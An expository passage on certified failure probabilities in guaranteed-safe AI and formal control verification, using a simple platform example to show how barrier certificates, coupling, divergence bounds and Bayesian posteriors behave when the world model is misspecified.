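# Certified failure probabilities and misspecified world models in provable AI safety

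## What is a certified failure probability, and what is it a probability of?

A certified failure probability is an upper bound on the chance that a system breaks its safety requirement, proved to hold within a stated mathematical model. The practice comes from control engineering and formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs rather than testing for them. The theory goes back to the 1960s and is usually applied to vehicles, robots and industrial controllers. More recently, several AI researchers have proposed that powerful AI systems should have such a bound too. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave the name guaranteed-safe AI to a family of proposals for giving an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee, proved relative to a mathematical description of the world.

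To get a certified failure probability, somebody writes down how the environment is supposed to behave, with probabilities for whatever is random in it, and uses a theorem to derive a number from that description. The result, such as "at most one in a million", looks like an accident rate, but accident rates come from counting events such as flights and crashes. A certified failure probability can be mathematically correct and still be far from the real failure rate, meaning how often the deployed system would fail in the world.

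### The parts of the claim

A very small system is enough to show all the parts. A motor has to hold a platform near a mark, and x measures how far the platform has drifted from it. Left alone, the platform would stay wherever the last disturbance had put it. The controller, which is the rule that picks an action from the current state, moves it a tenth of the way back at every step. So one step takes the position x to

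x' = 0.9x + w,

where w is a random disturbance, drawn afresh each time from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The platform starts at x = 0.

The world model describes how the platform responds to the motor and to disturbances. With the controller included, it reduces to this equation and the distribution of w. The specification formally defines what counts as failure, and within how many steps. Here the system fails if |x| reaches 1 at any point in the next 100 steps, a period called the horizon.

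Adding up the probabilities of all the disturbance sequences that end in failure is possible in principle but infeasible for a realistic system, so a certificate is used instead. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety certificate as a function on states whose properties, if they hold, establish safety. It replaces a condition on entire trajectories with a condition on single states, which is much easier to check. The program that checks it is called the verifier. The tutorial covers only systems without randomness. When a system has randomness, the certificate proves a bound on a probability.

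Put together, the claim has this form:

*If the world behaves as model M, then the probability of failure within T steps is at most p.*

The verifier checks that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it cannot check M, because M is one of its inputs. This is true even when the checking is very rigorous. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose certificates for deterministic systems and accepts a proposal only after every condition has been proved. The proofs come from automated solvers or from Lean, a proof assistant whose small trusted core checks each inference. When Lean is used, an AI agent may write only the body of the proof. The definitions, hypotheses and theorem stay fixed, and an audit rejects placeholders and unapproved axioms. The method verified certificates for 81 of 105 benchmark systems. These checks leave little room for errors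 of reasoning, but the equations of motion are among the fixed definitions. If someone has copied a friction term wrongly, Lean will still accept a valid proof about a system with the wrong friction.

### How the bound follows from the model

Take a function B that assigns a number to every state, and think of the number as a danger level. B has to meet three conditions:

- B(x) is at least 0 everywhere.
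- B(x) is at least 1 on every unsafe state.
- From any safe state x, the expected value of B one step later is at most B(x) + c, for some constant c ≥ 0.

Then the probability of failure within T steps, starting from x0, is at most B(x0) + cT. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) gives this bound as a special case of a theorem it derives from the work of the control theorist Harold Kushner.

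The proof is short. It rests on the notion of a supermartingale, a random process whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never above its present value. A gambler's fortune in a fair or unfavourable game is the standard example. The danger level B is not quite a supermartingale, since it may rise by c per step on average. So one adds a reserve that pays for the permitted rises in advance:

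W(t) = B(x(t)) + (T − t)c.

At each step, B rises by at most c in expectation and the reserve falls by exactly c, so W does not rise in expectation. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) uses the same technique. If the system fails, we freeze its state by convention. B then stays constant while the reserve keeps shrinking, so W is still a supermartingale. W is also never negative.

Now suppose the system fails at some step t ≤ T. Then B is at least 1 at that step, and so is W. The probability of failure is therefore at most the probability that W ever reaches 1, which Ville's inequality bounds. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) states the inequality for a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, which has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. After rescaling, the inequality shows that W reaches 1 with probability at most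 W(0), which is B(x0) + cT.

Ville's inequality can be explained with a gambler whose fortune is W and who stops playing the first time it reaches 1, or at step T if it never does. The game is not favourable, so the gambler's expected final fortune is at most W(0). The gambler leaves with at least 1 in every run where W reached 1, and with at least 0 in the others, so the expected final fortune is at least the probability that W reaches 1 by step T. That probability therefore cannot exceed W(0).

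If B were not allowed to rise (c = 0), the bound would be B(x0) for any horizon. But *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) cites the result that no such supermartingale exists on a bounded set where the noise does not die away. The platform's disturbances are normally distributed, so they can be arbitrarily large, though rarely, and over unlimited time a fatal one, or a fatal run of them, is certain to come. A certified failure probability for the platform would therefore be meaningless without a horizon.

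### The number for the platform, and where the noise went in

For the platform, B(x) = x² will do. It is never negative, and it is at least 1 exactly where |x| is at least 1. What remains is the expected value of B after one step:

E[(0.9x + w)²] = 0.81x² + 1.8x·E[w] + E[w²].

In the model, w has a mean of zero, so the middle term vanishes, and a standard deviation of 0.01, so the last term is 0.0001. The expected danger level is then 0.81x² + 0.0001, which is at most x² + 0.0001, so c = 0.0001 is valid. The platform starts at B(0) = 0. Over 100 steps the bound is 0 + 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a certified failure probability of one percent. Over 10,000 steps the same certificate gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

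The proof uses only two values for the noise, E[w] = 0 and E[w²] = 0.0001, and both enter at that one line. The rest of the argument would be the same with any other numbers. The general methods have the same weakness, because they also assume probabilities for the noise instead of getting them from the machine. Santoyo and colleagues compute the expectation from the moments of a normal distribution with mean zero. Other verifiers divide the range of the noise into cells and weight each cell by its assumed probability.

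The bound of 0.01 holds for any disturbance whose mean is zero and whose variance is at most 0.0001 at each step, given all earlier steps, because the calculation never used the shape of the normal distribution. That makes the bound fairly robust, but also very loose. Under the model as written, x has a standard deviation of about 0.023, so reaching 1 would take an excursion of more than 43 standard deviations, and the exact failure probability is below 10^−400. The certified number is an upper bound on the model's own failure probability, and is sometimes far larger than it.

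A different certificate gives a smaller upper bound. With B(x) = x⁶, the same kind of calculation gives c of about 1.2 × 10^−9 and a bound over 100 steps of 1.2 × 10^−7, or roughly one in eight million. The platform and what anyone knows about it are unchanged, but the bound now relies more on the model. The expectation of (0.9x + w)⁶ involves the fourth and sixth moments of the noise, which depend on how often large disturbances occur. People usually know these tails of the distribution worst, so the smaller bound depends more on the weaker part of the engineer's knowledge. I expect this to be the normal situation, not something peculiar to this example.

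### The same platform in two other worlds

Suppose the model is wrong. In one altered world the disturbances are twice as strong, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Redoing the sum with B = x² gives c = 0.0004 and a bound of 0.04, four times the certified figure. (The x⁶ bound suffers more. It grows by a factor of 64, to about one in 130,000.)

In the other altered world, the noise is as modelled, but a tilted floor or a sensor offset also pushes the platform by 0.1 in the same direction at every step. The equation becomes x' = 0.9x + 0.1 + w. Unlike random disturbances, which largely cancel one another, a steady push accumulates until the controller's pull balances it. Here that happens at 0.1/0.1 = 1, which is the failure line. The average position after t steps is 1 − 0.9^t, which reaches 0.99997 by step 100, so the probability of failure at that last step alone is about one half. The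 probability of failure at step 80 or step 100 is about 73 percent, and including the other steps can only raise it.

| World | c for B = x² | Bound over 100 steps | Actual probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 0.0001 | 0.01 | below 10^−400 |
| Noise doubled | 0.0004 | 0.04 | below 10^−100 |
| Constant push of 0.1 | 0.053 | 5.3 (empty) | above 0.7 |

Doubling the noise invalidates the original proof, but the platform's failure probability is still far below 0.01 because the bound happened to be loose enough to allow for the error. The push makes the conclusion false, with a failure probability more than seventy times the bound. Using the sharper certificate would have made matters worse, since the engineer would have had a proven bound of one in eight million for a platform that fails most of the time.

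The guarantee fails in the pushed world because the engineer's model left out the push, not because the method is faulty. If the engineer had included the push, the calculation with B = x² would have given a bound of 5.3, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The push is a large omission, at ten times the standard deviation of the assumed noise.

Giacobbe and colleagues have a similar example with a robot. It starts at distance 10 from its target, and each step either moves it forward 0.01 or makes it slip back 0.01. On flat ground it slips a quarter of the time, so the distance shrinks by 0.005 per step on average, and the distance serves as a certificate that the robot will reach the target with probability one. Then they add a slope between positions 3 and 7 that makes slipping more likely. Any slope breaks the certificate's condition as written, but on a gentle slope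 the robot still makes progress on average and still arrives. At the steepest setting in their example, it slips every time it reaches position 5, so its real probability of arriving is zero, although the certified probability is one.

### Four numbers that look alike

Safety reports can contain several quantities between 0 and 1 that all sound like "the probability of failure". They measure different things, and the platform is simple enough to show how they differ.

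The probability discussed so far is the probability under one model. The equation and the noise distribution are taken as given, and only the draws of w are random. A certificate gives an upper bound on this probability.

An engineer who is unsure of the model may prefer a posterior-averaged probability. The engineer lists candidate models, gives each a prior probability, updates these on data, and averages the models' failure probabilities using the updated weights (the posterior). Suppose the platform's noise is either 0.01 or 0.02, with certified bounds of 0.01 and 0.04, and the data give these two models weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The average bound is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.013. This number reflects the engineer's uncertainty about the model as well as the randomness in the platform. Any particular platform has only one noise level, and its failure rate may be far from the average.

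A confidence level describes a procedure for drawing conclusions from data. If 300 independent trials of the platform produce no failure, a statistician can report with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, because a platform with a 1 percent failure rate would pass all 300 trials only about 5 percent of the time. The 95 percent measures how rarely such a procedure misleads its users, not the chance that the platform is safe, and it assumes that the trials resemble deployment. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which deals with the reliability of AI agents working in stages, makes such limits explicit by defining a certificate as a confidence bound, the assumptions behind it and a scope. The certificate does not apply outside that scope, for example after a model upgrade.

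The real failure rate is how often the platform fails over many 100-step runs on the actual floor, and its definition doesn't involve a model. In the pushed world this rate is above 0.7, while the engineer's certificate gives 0.01 and the posterior average is 0.013, even though the arithmetic is correct in both.

That posterior average accounts for uncertainty about the model only among the candidates it includes. A model, or a family of models, is misspecified when it does not contain the process that generates the data. The opposite condition, called realizability, is that the true process is among the candidates and has positive prior probability. In the pushed world, the engineer's family of two models is misspecified. Both models have a mean disturbance of zero, so any weighted average of them leaves out the push.

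*SafeCommit* (2026), a method for deciding when an AI agent may safely act on what it has stored in memory, accounts for this gap with a separate term. It first proposes a set of possible worlds, then uses calibration data to decide which to keep. The true world can be missing because the proposal step never listed it (probability at most β) or because calibration dropped it after it was listed (probability at most α), so the total probability that it is missing is at most α + β. Calibration data can be used to estimate α but not β, which requires separate audits of the proposal step.

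A guarantee can hold even when its model is misspecified. If the engineer had assumed noise of 0.02 when the truth was 0.01, the model would have been wrong, but the bound of 0.04 would still have been valid. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) makes the point more generally for systems that learn their dynamics as they operate. The safety guarantee may fail if the true dynamics lie outside the model's range of uncertainty, but the system stays safe as long as the model's worst case is at least as pessimistic as the truth. The direction of the error has to be judged for the particular failure in question, and knowing it for certain requires knowing a good deal about the true process.

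### Neural networks as certificates

A certificate like x² can be found by hand, but for a drone with nonlinear dynamics and a neural network controller, there may be no simple formula that works, and researchers increasingly train a second neural network to be the certificate. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the usual loop. A learner trains the network on sampled states until it appears to satisfy the conditions. A verifier then searches the whole state space for a point where they fail. If it finds one, the learner adds that point to its training examples, and the loop repeats until the verifier finds none. The guarantee comes only from the verifier's final check, which uses full knowledge of the model.

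In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) use a certificate of this kind to prove that, under several neural controllers, the system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state, with probabilities as high as 99.9999 percent. Their certificate V is at most 1 where the system starts and must fall in expectation at every step until the system reaches the goal. Because V only has to fall until then, they don't need the allowance c. On unsafe states, V must be at least 1 divided by the tolerated failure probability. For a tolerance of one in a million, V must therefore rise from at most 1 in the starting region to at least 1,000,000 on unsafe states.

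That climb makes the certificate hard to verify. The verifier checks a grid of points and uses a bound on the steepness of V to cover the gaps between them, so a steep certificate needs a very fine grid. Badings and colleagues let the network represent the logarithm of V, which has to climb only to about 13.8, and they compute tighter bounds on steepness. These are real advances in verification, and they raised the certified probability from 99 to 99.9999 percent. The distribution of disturbances is still an assumption in the problem statement, and neither advance tests whether it matches the disturbances the controller will meet.

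Scale is the other difficulty. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) build the check into training. Their loss function adds up the worst-case violations over cells that cover the state space, and the certificate is valid when the loss reaches zero. They trained a controller and a certificate together for a simplified model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft and proved a success probability of at least 0.95. Their largest fully verified system had five dimensions and took almost 32 hours and about 342,000 cells.

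For ten dimensions they fall back on checking a million randomly sampled states, which takes about a minute and a half. The resulting success probability is at least 0.999994, provided the certificate's conditions hold everywhere. However, the conditions may fail on a region containing up to 0.00013 of the sampling distribution's probability, and the confidence that the region is no larger than that is 1 − 10^−9. This confidence accounts only for the randomness in which states were sampled. The program evaluates the assumed equations at each sampled state and never observes the system they are meant to describe.

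Other groups look for easier ways to get a certificate. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) also removes the back-and-forth between training and verification, by pushing whole sets of states through the network during training. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) start from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward and usually keeps a running estimate of future reward, called the value function. They prove that if the reward is suitable and the controller meets its specification with probability one, a certificate can be read directly from the exact value function. Their experiments confirm this on a small grid world with random moves. If the result carries over to large systems, training a controller would also produce most of a proof.

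The assumptions behind these methods have changed less than their search techniques. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reviews work that trains controllers and certificates together and finds that most of it assumes full knowledge of the system.

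## How far can the real failure rate lie from the certified one?

Most engineers believe that their model is close to the real machine but not exact, and hope that a guarantee proved for the model roughly holds for the machine. How well it holds depends on how they measure closeness, and for rare failures the usual measures lead to very different answers.

### Two measures of error

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. It equals 1 minus the area that lies under both of their density curves. In the platform example, the assumed noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. Doubling that standard deviation gives a distribution at a distance of 0.32 from the assumed one, and adding the constant push of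 0.1 to the assumed noise gives one at a distance of 0.9999994.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the true distribution differs from the model. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from the true distribution, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's true probability to its probability under the model. It is 0 when the model is right, has no upper limit, and is infinite if something that can happen has probability 0 under the model. The divergence from the model is 0.81 for the doubled noise and 50 for the pushed noise. If disturbances at different steps are independent, their divergences add up, so 100 steps of doubled noise have a divergence of 81.

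### How small errors add up

Suppose that, from any state and after any history, the model's and the world's distributions for the next state are within ε of each other in total variation. A standard argument called coupling then bounds the difference between the two failure probabilities. In this argument, the model and the world run side by side, with their random draws arranged so that the two agree as often as possible.

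Both start in the same state. Their distributions for the next state overlap in an area of at least 1 − ε, so with that probability one can draw a single state from the overlap and give it to both. Otherwise each draws from the part of its own distribution that lies outside the overlap, and the two separate. Each process, looked at alone, still follows its own probabilities exactly. While they are together the same construction works again, so after T steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. Two identical runs either both fail or both stay safe. Only the runs that separated can make a difference, and therefore

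|real failure probability − model's failure probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T,

which is never more than εT.

No bound smaller than 1 − (1 − ε)^T holds in general. Bian and Abate (2017) prove this in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* by comparing a system that never fails with one that fails with probability ε at each step. Over T steps, their failure probabilities differ by exactly this amount.

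The bound can still be loose for a particular system. Bian and Abate apply it to a weather model in which humidity varies continuously. They divide humidity into 1,000 levels, which introduces an error of up to 0.001 per day. The simplified model gives a probability of 0.3654 for two consecutive rainy days within the next three. The bound guarantees that this is within 0.003 of the exact probability, but the actual difference is only 0.0004.

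They also show why the comparison must cover every event. Some earlier definitions of closeness group similar states and compare only the probabilities of reaching each group. But a long chain of states, each almost the same as its neighbour, can connect a state that always leads to failure with one that never does. If the whole chain counts as one group, two systems can pass the test for any ε even though their failure probabilities after two steps differ by 1.

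A certified failure probability of one in a million is of little use unless the world model is extremely accurate. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.0001 allows an extra failure probability of 0.095, so the certified 10^−6 adds almost nothing to the total bound. Raising the certified success probability from 99 to 99.9999 percent, as Badings and colleagues did, would lower the total bound only from 0.105 to 0.095. To keep the model's error below 10^−6 over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about 10^−9.

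On the platform, if the failure line is one metre from the mark, a push that changes the noise distribution by 10^−9 is 25 picometres per step, less than the width of an atom. No one can measure a motor that precisely, and even ruling out a single kind of event at a rate of 10^−9 per step takes about three billion trouble-free steps.

### The footnote in the guaranteed-safe AI paper

Dalrymple and colleagues use the same formula in a footnote. Suppose there is reason to believe that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step over n steps, and that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) provably satisfies the specification in the model. Then one should believe that the policy will satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. They offer this as a very simple example of how a guarantee can account for uncertainty about the model.

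The formula is right, but the bound ε has to hold in whatever state the system has reached, given that the model has been right so far. An average over past data is not enough, because a policy may steer the system into the states where the model is least accurate. The footnote also assumes the policy is certain to succeed in the model. If the certificate leaves a failure probability p, one has to add p to the total.

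The phrase "wrong with probability ε" also needs care, because the formula works only if the world behaves as the model does in all other cases. A steady push instead makes the model slightly wrong at every step, and this error can be converted into an ε only with a measure such as total variation.

The formula also doesn't fit every kind of doubt. If an engineer knows only that each step carries a risk of at most ε, and nothing about how the risks are related, the guarantee is 1 − nε. For ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, that is 0.900, slightly below the formula's 0.905. But suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the floor is tilted throughout the run, and otherwise it stays level. If the policy is certain to succeed on a level floor, the platform meets its specification with a probability of at least 99 percent for any number of steps. Putting 0.01 into the formula as a risk per step would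 give 0.00004 after 1,000 steps.

### The simulation lemma

The same idea has been known in reinforcement learning for over twenty years as the simulation lemma. The lemma bounds the difference between a policy's value in the model and its value in the world. A policy's value is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ below 1.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the standard version of the lemma very loose. Its proof adds more misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1. They instead track the overlap between the real and modelled distributions, at least a fraction 1 − ε of which remains after each step, as in the coupling argument. This gives the best possible bound. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy's value can exceed 100. If the rewards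 are known and the transitions are off by 0.01 in total variation, the old bound on the error in a policy's value is 99 and the new one is 49.75.

Total reward is more sensitive to model error than a failure probability. A system can fail only once, but a run that separates early can lose reward at every later step, so the error in total reward at first grows with the square of the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this quadratic growth as the reason some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time in a learned model. The survey also covers a version of the lemma that averages the model's error over the training data, which requires a second term for the difference between the policy that collected the data and the policy under evaluation.

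*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that better mathematics will not remove the dependence on the horizon, and looks for improvement in how the simulator is trained.

### Why rare failures are the hard case

Total variation limits the absolute error in a probability. An error of 0.001 hardly matters if the model's probability is 0.3, but if the model's probability is 10^−6, the error is a thousand times as large as the probability itself. Relative error is usually what matters for rare events, as Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013) point out in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*.

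A bound on likelihood ratios limits the relative error in the failure probability. If no next state is ever more than r times as likely in the world as in the model, then no sequence of T steps is more than r^T times as likely, and the real failure probability is at most r^T times the model's. With r = 1.01, the factor over 100 steps is about 2.7, so if the model's failure probability is one in a million, the real one is at most about 2.7 in a million. Total variation gives a much weaker bound here. A ratio of at most 1.01 implies that ε is at most 0.01, and the coupling bound then allows the real failure probability to exceed the model's by as much as 0.63.

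Over 1,000 steps the factor is about 21,000, which raises the one-in-a-million probability to 2 percent. So the ratio bound keeps small probabilities small only over short horizons.

A bounded ratio is also a strong assumption. With normally distributed noise, any error in the mean makes the ratio unbounded far out in one of the tails. An error in the standard deviation does so only if the engineer understates it, so overstating the noise a little is much safer. If the engineer assumes 0.01 and the truth is 0.0101, the ratio grows without limit, though slowly, and is still only about 2.7 at ten standard deviations. With the two values swapped, it never exceeds 1.01.

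KL divergence looks like a natural compromise, since people often fit models by minimising it. Pinsker's inequality uses it to bound total variation. In the form that *A Framework for Improving the Reliability of Black-box Variational Inference* (2022) uses, the probabilities of an event under two distributions differ by at most the square root of half the KL divergence.

For ordinary probabilities, this can be a real improvement on coupling. If the KL divergence is 2 × 10^−8 per step, Pinsker's inequality gives an ε of at most 0.0001 for each step, and coupling gives a bound of 0.095 over 1,000 steps. Adding up the divergences first, to 2 × 10^−5, and applying the inequality once to the entire run gives a bound of 0.003, which is about thirty times tighter.

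For a failure probability of one in a million, 0.003 is still useless. To get the error down to 10^−6, Pinsker's inequality requires a KL divergence of at most 2 × 10^−12 over the entire run. Part of the trouble is the inequality itself. A KL divergence of K allows an event's probability to rise from p to q only if

q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

Under this exact condition, a divergence of 3.9 × 10^−7 guarantees that the real failure rate is at most twice a certified rate of one in a million. Pinsker's inequality gives the same guarantee only if the divergence is nearly 200,000 times smaller.

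The rest of the problem is that KL divergence averages over outcomes, so rare events carry little weight. Keeping only the model's failing runs defines a world in which failure is certain, and its KL divergence from the model is exactly −log p, as *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) notes. For p = 10^−6 that is 13.8. Over 1,000 steps it averages 0.014 per step, about a sixtieth of the divergence caused by doubling the platform's noise. So by this per-step measure, a model can fit a world very well even if the system always fails there.

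A distribution can have a tiny KL divergence from a model and still make rare events far more probable than the model does. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, show that every KL neighbourhood of a model, however small, contains distributions whose tail probabilities fall only as fast as a constant times 1/(log p)², where p is the model's tail probability. If p is 10^−400, 1/(log p)² is about one in a million. They call such worst cases neither useful nor interesting, and recommend using Rényi divergences instead.

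A Rényi divergence has an order α. At α = 1 it is the KL divergence, and higher orders give more weight to outcomes that the model badly underrates. For α above 1, the bound of Atar and colleagues comes to

real probability ≤ (model's probability)^((α − 1)/α) × (average of ratio^α under the model)^(1/α),

where "ratio" is the likelihood ratio of world to model. At α = 2 a failure probability of one in a million turns into one in a thousand, times a factor for the model's error. As α grows, the bound approaches the one from the largest likelihood ratio. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) also uses Rényi divergences to describe uncertainty about tails.

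The platform with doubled noise shows how much the choice matters. In the original model its failure probability over 100 steps is below 10^−400. Each measure gives a different limit on the failure probability in the noisier world:

| Measure of the model's error | Limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| Total variation, by coupling | 1 (empty) |
| KL divergence, by Pinsker's inequality | above 1 (empty) |
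| KL divergence, by the exact condition | 0.09 |
| Rényi divergence of order 1.25 | 10^−62 |
| Largest likelihood ratio | infinite (empty) |
| *Actual failure probability* | *below 10^−100* |

The Rényi bound is the fifth root of 10^−400, which is 10^−80, times an error factor of 2^60. Every bound in the table is calculated from the model's own failure probability, which can be computed here only because the platform is so simple. For an engineer who knows only the certified 0.01, none of these bounds rules anything out. Recomputing the certificate for the stronger noise gives a tighter bound of 0.04.

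### When errors do not accumulate

Coupling by overlap counts two states as different even if they are very close. In many controlled systems, such a small difference soon disappears. On the platform, one can instead couple the model and the world by giving both the same disturbances. Each step then shrinks the existing distance between them by a tenth, so a constant push that the model lacks can separate them by at most ten times its size.

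With a push of 0.001, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the total variation distance from the model is 0.04 per step, and the coupling bound over 100 steps is 0.98. But the push moves the platform by at most 0.01, and the failure probability is still below 10^−400. Systems that shrink differences in this way are called contracting.

Even with contraction, the earlier push of 0.1 can add up to ten times its size, which is the distance to the failure line. In a system that instead magnifies differences by 10% per step, a constant push would add up to almost 138,000 times its size after 100 steps.

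A certificate can also have slack that absorbs an error in the model. With B(x) = x², the expected danger level falls by 0.19x² at each step, while the noise adds 0.0001. Far from the mark, this fall more than offsets the effect of a small push. A push of 0.001 raises the constant c from 0.0001 to 0.000105, and the certified failure probability from 0.01 to 0.0105. To use this bound, the engineer only needs to know that the push is no larger than 0.001.

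Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, turn this into a general condition for systems with finitely many states. Their certificate V, which proves that a system will reach its goal with probability one, is the expected number of steps to the goal in a learned model. In that model, V therefore falls by exactly 1 per step on average. Let η be the sum of all absolute differences between the learned and the true transition probabilities, and let V_max be the largest value of V. Replacing the learned probabilities with the true ones changes the expected next value of V by at most η × V_max. If that product is below 1, V still falls on average under the true probabilities, so the real system also reaches its goal with probability one.

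In one of the seven small systems tested, a grid world, V_max was 5 and η was 0.01, so the error used only a twentieth of the slack. In another, with 100 states, one rare transition raised V_max to 10,667, and the same η made the product of η and V_max 107. The condition failed in three of the seven systems, yet the certificate remained valid in all of them. The condition is pessimistic because it multiplies the total error by the largest value of V, even if the two occur in different states.

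The same step works for a bound on failure. With B capped at 1, an error of ε in total variation raises B's expected next value by at most ε. So c rises by at most ε and the bound by at most εT, which matches the simpler form of the coupling result. The bound rises by less where the certificate has slack.

### A large change in a known place

The bounds so far require the error to be small everywhere. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) covers the case where the system's behaviour may have changed completely, but only in a known region. In its example, water has spilled in one room of a warehouse, and nobody knows how the warehouse robot will move on the wet floor.

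VeRecycle starts from a neural certificate C of the kind Badings and colleagues train, with a value of at most 1 where the robot starts. Let ρ be the success probability that C certifies, and m the lowest value of C in the changed region. Until the robot enters that region, the old proof still applies, and by Ville's inequality C reaches m with probability at most 1/m. VeRecycle in effect counts any entry into the region as a failure, so the new guarantee is the smaller of ρ and 1 − 1/m. If m is 10, the robot still succeeds with probability at least 0.9, or ρ if that is lower, whatever effect the water has on the robot.

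Lutz and colleagues prove that this is the best guarantee the old certificate can give without further knowledge, since the robot might get stuck permanently in the changed region. If m is below 1, the old certificate gives no guarantee.

The calculation needs only a lower bound on the neural network's output over the region, with no retraining. In one example, the robot's certified probability of getting from one room to the next falls from 0.88 to 0.70 after a change in a nearby room. For longer journeys, the method updates the guarantee for each leg and searches for the best route. When the spill reduces the guarantee for the robot's usual route to zero, the method finds another route with a certified success probability of at least 0.33.

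The experiments covered 63 combinations of a task and a changed room. Lutz and colleagues compared VeRecycle with certification methods that treat the changed room as unsafe. Training a new certificate from scratch took 919 seconds on average, and VeRecycle cut the computing cost by three orders of magnitude. For complete journeys through the warehouse, the average guarantees were:

| Method | Change next to the goal | Change elsewhere | All |
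|---|---|---|---|
| VeRecycle | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Retraining from the old certificate | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Training from scratch | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Retraining from the old certificate did clearly better when the change was next to the goal. In that case, the certificates for the last part of the route were loose, with unnecessarily low values in rooms the robot had little reason to enter, and retraining could raise those values.

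The same reasoning works for the platform. Suppose the floor is sound within half a unit of the mark and completely unknown beyond that. B = x² is at least 0.25 in the unknown part, so the probability that the platform gets there within 100 steps is at most 0.01/0.25, or 4 percent. The failure probability over those steps is therefore also at most 4 percent, however bad the outer floor is.

VeRecycle works without a model of the new dynamics, but it requires the boundary of the changed region and an old model that is exactly right outside that boundary. A spill or a new obstacle may meet these conditions. The constant push does not, because it acts everywhere, including at the platform's starting point. The changed region is therefore the entire state space, and no part of the guarantee still holds.

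## What does a Bayesian posterior say when none of its models is true?

Bounding the effect of a wrong model requires a figure for how wrong it may be. Bayesian inference appears to avoid this requirement by averaging the failure probability over a posterior on many models, so that no particular model has to be right. For this reason, some proposals for AI guardrails derive their harm bounds from a posterior.

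For the platform, such an average covers doubt about whether the noise is 0.01 or 0.02. But the posterior weights always add up to 1 over the candidates, so they leave no probability for the case where all of them are wrong. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, point out that a reasoner who only ever updates a prior is in effect certain that one of the candidates is exactly true, although no working statistician believes this. In their view, adding a "none of the above" candidate is more than a small technical fix, because someone would have to specify how probable the data are under that candidate, and the answer would generally change the posterior a good deal.

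### Where the posterior settles

Take two candidates, A and B, and independent observations from a true distribution q that may be neither. The argument has four steps.

1. By Bayes' rule, each observation x multiplies the odds of A against B by the likelihood ratio A(x)/B(x).
2. The logarithm of the odds is therefore a sum, with one term log(A(x)/B(x)) for each observation.
3. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches its expected value under q. Since log(A/B) = log(q/B) − log(q/A), that value is the KL divergence of q from B minus the KL divergence of q from A.
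4. After n observations the log odds are therefore roughly n times this difference. If A is closer to the truth in KL divergence, the odds in its favour grow exponentially.

Where the posterior converges depends only on the difference between the two divergences. If both candidates are terrible but A is slightly better, A's posterior probability still goes to 1, so it doesn't measure how bad A is.

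In the pushed world, the disturbances have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Suppose the engineer measures them and updates the probabilities of the two mean-zero candidates. The KL divergence of the true distribution is 50 from the candidate with noise 0.01 and 12.8 from the one with noise 0.02. A typical measurement therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the noisier candidate by about 10^16, and the posterior-averaged bound becomes 0.04 almost at once, although the platform fails more than 70 percent of the time.

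Allowing every possible standard deviation doesn't help much. The closest mean-zero normal then has a standard deviation of about 0.1, because a mean-zero model can represent the push only as noise. In that model, disturbances in opposite directions largely cancel, and the platform's failure probability over 100 steps is at most 0.0015.

The four steps are not enough when there are infinitely many candidates, because a huge number of poor candidates might together keep a large share of the probability. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that the posterior still concentrates around the closest candidate under two main conditions. The prior must put enough probability near that candidate, and the family must not be too complex, as measured by the number of sets needed to cover it.

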